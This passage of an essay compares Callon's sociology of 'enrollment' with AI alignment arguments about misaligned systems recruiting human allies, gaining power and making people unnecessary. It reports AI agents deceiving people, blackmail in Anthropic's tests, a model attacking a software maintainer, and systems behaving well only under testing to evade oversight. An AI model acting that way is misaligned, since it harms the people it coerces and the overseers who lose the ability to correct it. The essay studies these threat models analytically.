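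In the version told in Callon's terms, Tom's backup looks like any other favor, so someone who read only that version might approve of the agent's campaign. The alignment version alone would not show how the farmers bargained. The farmers got drought warnings because the agent needed their signatures, and they may have had good reasons of their own to want the project to continue.

Enrollment and misalignment can vary independently. If Ruth had told the agent to save the project by any means, every event in Callon's version could stay the same, but the researcher would have to ask about Ruth's intentions as well as the agent's. If the farmers, the insurer, Tom and the council had all turned the agent down, it would have enrolled nobody but would be just as misaligned.

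Enrollment and misalignment can each occur without the other. The beach cleanup agent enrolls people when it finds volunteers, but it isn't misaligned, because the organizer asked for them. The UK AI Security Institute described Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project as an alignment failure, but there is no sign that the maintainer accepted the role the model tried to give him.

### Allies, devices and indispensability

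The two vocabularies still have a lot in common.

| Callon's study | Alignment argument | Flood case |
|---|---|---|
| Allies who accept roles | People who rent servers, do physical work or hold property | Farmers, insurer, Tom |
| Rivals and other obstacles | Developers, investigators and anyone else who might shut the system down | Mr. Hale and the national forecast |
| Devices of interessement | Payments, promises, lies and threats | Text alerts, gauge readings, the "backup" |
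| Obligatory passage point | A system too useful to give up | The local forecasts |
| Dissidence | People notice what the system is doing and correct it | None so far |

Enrollment and the alignment concern are most alike in how an enroller becomes indispensable. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and will design vaccines or political strategies in return for food and entertainment. Their help would be very hard to refuse in a pandemic, and a candidate who went without it might lose a Senate race to one who used it. As more people relied on the chimps, the chimps would have more opportunities to take power for themselves.

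The chimps become an obligatory passage point without having to tell anyone what to want. Callon's biologists, by contrast, had to argue that the fishermen needed them before their research had produced any results, and the fishermen could ignore them and still have a profitable Christmas. Carlsmith expects AI systems to demonstrate their usefulness in testing, which would make them harder to turn down.

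Carlsmith also expects a misaligned system to understand what the people testing it want to see. It would have reason to behave well in tests and to appeal to people's moral concern about how they treat it, whether or not that concern was justified, though he thinks it would be justified in at least some cases. The campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that some people would be sympathetic to such appeals, even though the model's users seem to have largely organized themselves.

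Dissidence gives some reason to doubt that a misaligned AI could keep its allies. The fishermen took the scallops within two years, and any of Karnofsky's allies could go to the police. But the AI might need them only for a short time. Callon remarks in a note that once a young scallop's shell has formed, it protects the scallop from starfish and certain other predators. Similarly, a system with its own power supply, factories and robots might have little to fear from an ally who later changed sides.

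### Goals, lies and bargains

Callon didn't need to say much about why his biologists acted, because he was describing events that had already happened. Alignment researchers have to predict what a system will do, so they need to know its goals. These goals needn't involve feelings. Carlsmith points out in a note that an AI could have reason to harm people it didn't hate if they were competing with it for resources or threatening its objectives.

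Callon treats tricks as one means of enrollment among others, while alignment researchers pay special attention to deception because it makes other evidence unreliable. Callon judges a spokesman by whether the people he speaks for go along with him. Tom went along with the agent, but only because he didn't know what he was helping it do. If a system is good at deceiving people, a lack of dissidence is very weak evidence that they would agree if they knew the facts. Similarly, penalizing a system for lying in training may only teach it to avoid the lies that people would detect.

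Callon traces relationships that "become visible and plausible only after the event." He asks who could have predicted that the anchorage of scallops would affect the fishermen. A historian can sensibly wait until after the event, but alignment researchers can't, because they think one failure could be permanent. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an engineered virus, which can keep spreading after it escapes, whereas the damage from a collapsed bridge is limited.

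Carlsmith also discusses "warning shots," early failures in weaker systems that people can still correct. Callon's method would suit these failures well, since investigators could trace how the system won people's help and where they stopped cooperating. But Carlsmith expects fewer warning shots as systems get better at predicting when people will catch them, so a year without incidents might mean either that developers had solved the problem or that systems had learned to hide it.

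Bargaining is harder to fit into the alignment argument. In Callon's study, the enroller has to make concessions, and the project changes as others join it. The flood agent took on droughts as well as floods because the farmers asked. In arguments about takeover, the AI's goals usually stay fixed while it collects allies. This may be a reasonable simplification for an AI that can deceive everyone, but it is less reasonable for one that has to keep thousands of people willing to help. If those people want pensions and clean water, the AI will have to provide both for as long as it needs their help.

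Carlsmith considers arrangements in which people share power with misaligned systems they can't remove. He thinks the situation would already be dire, and he doubts that such arrangements would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reason to gain more power. The flood case suggests that concessions may not be much comfort, since the farmers changed the services the agent provided but did nothing to make it more honest with Tom or the council.

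An observer who follows Callon would also have to describe alignment researchers in the same terms as everyone else. The researchers' problematization is to tell governments that governments want their citizens to survive, that unsafe AI stands in the way, and that they need alignment research to get past it. Jascha Bareis and Clemens Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and locking in political decisions. Their argument is a good reason to check who benefits from the warnings, but it doesn't make the warnings false. The biologists at St. Brieuc benefited from warning about the ruin of the Bay, and the catch did fall steeply.

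### Power-seeking and the blackmail test

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, tries to separate the term "power-seeking" from predictions of catastrophe. Its account is "new materialist", meaning it treats material things as active participants in social life. It starts from Latour's idea that nonhuman actors may authorize, allow, afford or encourage, and adds that they can also seek.

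This broad definition of power-seeking usefully draws attention to chatbots that people already use. The companion apps that tried to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye are worth studying even if no AI ever attempts a takeover. But the broader the definition, the less we learn about a particular system from knowing that it qualifies. If nonhumans in general can seek power, calling an AI system power-seeking doesn't show that it understands what power would get it and plans accordingly, which is what worries Carlsmith. Both uses of the term are legitimate, but evidence that a system seeks power in one sense isn't evidence that it does in the other. The banality of today's chatbots also wouldn't refute a prediction about more capable agents.

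The dispute over motives also affects how people interpret Anthropic's blackmail test of June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in various scenarios. In the blackmail scenario, as chorrocks recounts in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, a model managed a simulated company's email, had the task of promoting American industrial competitiveness, and could try to prevent an impending event. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports that models that normally refused harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when their goals required it. It describes them as acting "independently and intentionally."

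In Callon's terms, the blackmail was an attempt to enroll someone, by pressure, in the role of not interfering. No real person was blackmailed, so the test is evidence about what models will try but not about whether people would give in.

The blogger chorrocks disputes that the models were trying to preserve themselves, and argues that they were completing a pattern from science fiction about threatened machines and from the researchers' own expectations. Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, reports a related problem in writing about existential risk. In the work it summarizes, a significant portion of authors relied on anthropomorphic ideas of AI, and some attributed consciousness or sentience to it.

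Skeptics have also corrected the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the researchers told the model to use TaskRabbit, gave it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. So the idea of hiring a human came from people. The model made up the lie about its eyesight, but the article attributes this to the way chatbots improvise plausible text.

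The correction makes the case much weaker as an example of an AI recruiting someone on its own initiative. But calling chatbots improvisers poorly describes what agents can do now. The malicious code and fake accounts that Claude Mythos 5 used in the UK AI Security Institute's test fit together as a plan, whatever produced them.

In its summary, Anthropic said it knew of no real-world cases of agentic misalignment, its term for the behavior in the blackmail test. That became less reassuring in February 2026, when the agent whose code Scott Shambaugh had rejected published an attack on him by name. This wasn't blackmail, since Shambaugh's account doesn't describe a threat in advance, but it happened outside a test.

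Even if the models were only completing a pattern, an executive who received a blackmail email would still have to decide what to do about it. A system that can carry out a harmful plan is dangerous whether or not it has experiences. chorrocks acknowledges that systems that reliably produce harmful outputs raise questions of accountability, regardless of how they produce them.

The mechanism matters for predicting when the behavior will happen. If models blackmail people because a scenario resembles science fiction, they should do it less in ordinary office scenarios, or when they believe the target is real. But in the institute's replay of its test, Mythos 5 was no less likely to attack when researchers told it that its target was real. This is only one scenario, and the model may not have believed the researchers, but the result counts against the idea that models do such things only when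 they think nobody real is involved.

### When nobody needs to be recruited

Karnofsky worries that AI systems could win people's cooperation and use it against humanity. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe almost the opposite danger, that AI will make human cooperation unnecessary. This could happen without any system seeking power or coordinating with others.

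Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone who buys a coffee benefits from the work of farmers, drivers and baristas who wanted to earn a living, and she can pay for it because she earns one too. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do even more than voting to keep governments responsive, and that people tend to overlook it because they have never seen it disappear.

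If AI systems could do most work better and more cheaply than people, competition would push companies to replace their staff. Workers would lose income and could no longer pressure employers by striking. A government that got most of its taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like governments that depend on oil revenue. Automated police and soldiers would be less likely than human ones to refuse an order on moral grounds. Companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against laws that might slow the process.

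Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain comfortable but have little influence, and a worse one in which people can't compete with AI systems for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. They don't think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

In Callon's terms, people are currently an obligatory passage point for governments and companies, and AI could provide a way around them. Similarly, once the French scallop program relied on hatcheries, empty collectors in the Bay could no longer stall it. Before that, the fishermen could ruin the biologists' plan because it depended on their leaving the scallops alone.

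*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. It is less certain that institutions stop serving people when they no longer need people's help. Norway, for example, has remained a responsive democracy despite its oil wealth. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on Norwegians to staff its offices and police force, so it isn't a full test of what would happen if AI replaced them.

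The two dangers may matter at different times. A misaligned AI would need human allies most while people still ran the factories, power stations and armies. Carlsmith notes that such a system could control automated infrastructure more easily than infrastructure that requires human labor. As companies and governments automate more work, a misaligned AI would need to recruit fewer people, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

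The number of AI systems caught recruiting people could therefore fall while the danger grows, so it would help to also track how much of national income goes to wages, how much tax revenue comes from workers, and which decisions officials can still reverse.

People might still have roles in an economy that didn't need their labor. Kulveit and colleagues imagine networks of AI systems using most people as a resource in cultural conflicts that those people barely understand. Such people might resemble Tom, who did what the agent asked without knowing what it was for.

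The farmers in the flood case were better placed than Tom. They got drought warnings because the agent needed their signatures, which mattered because the council cared what farmers thought. If the county got most of its revenue from data centers, the council might ignore the letter, and the agent would have little reason to ask the farmers for anything.
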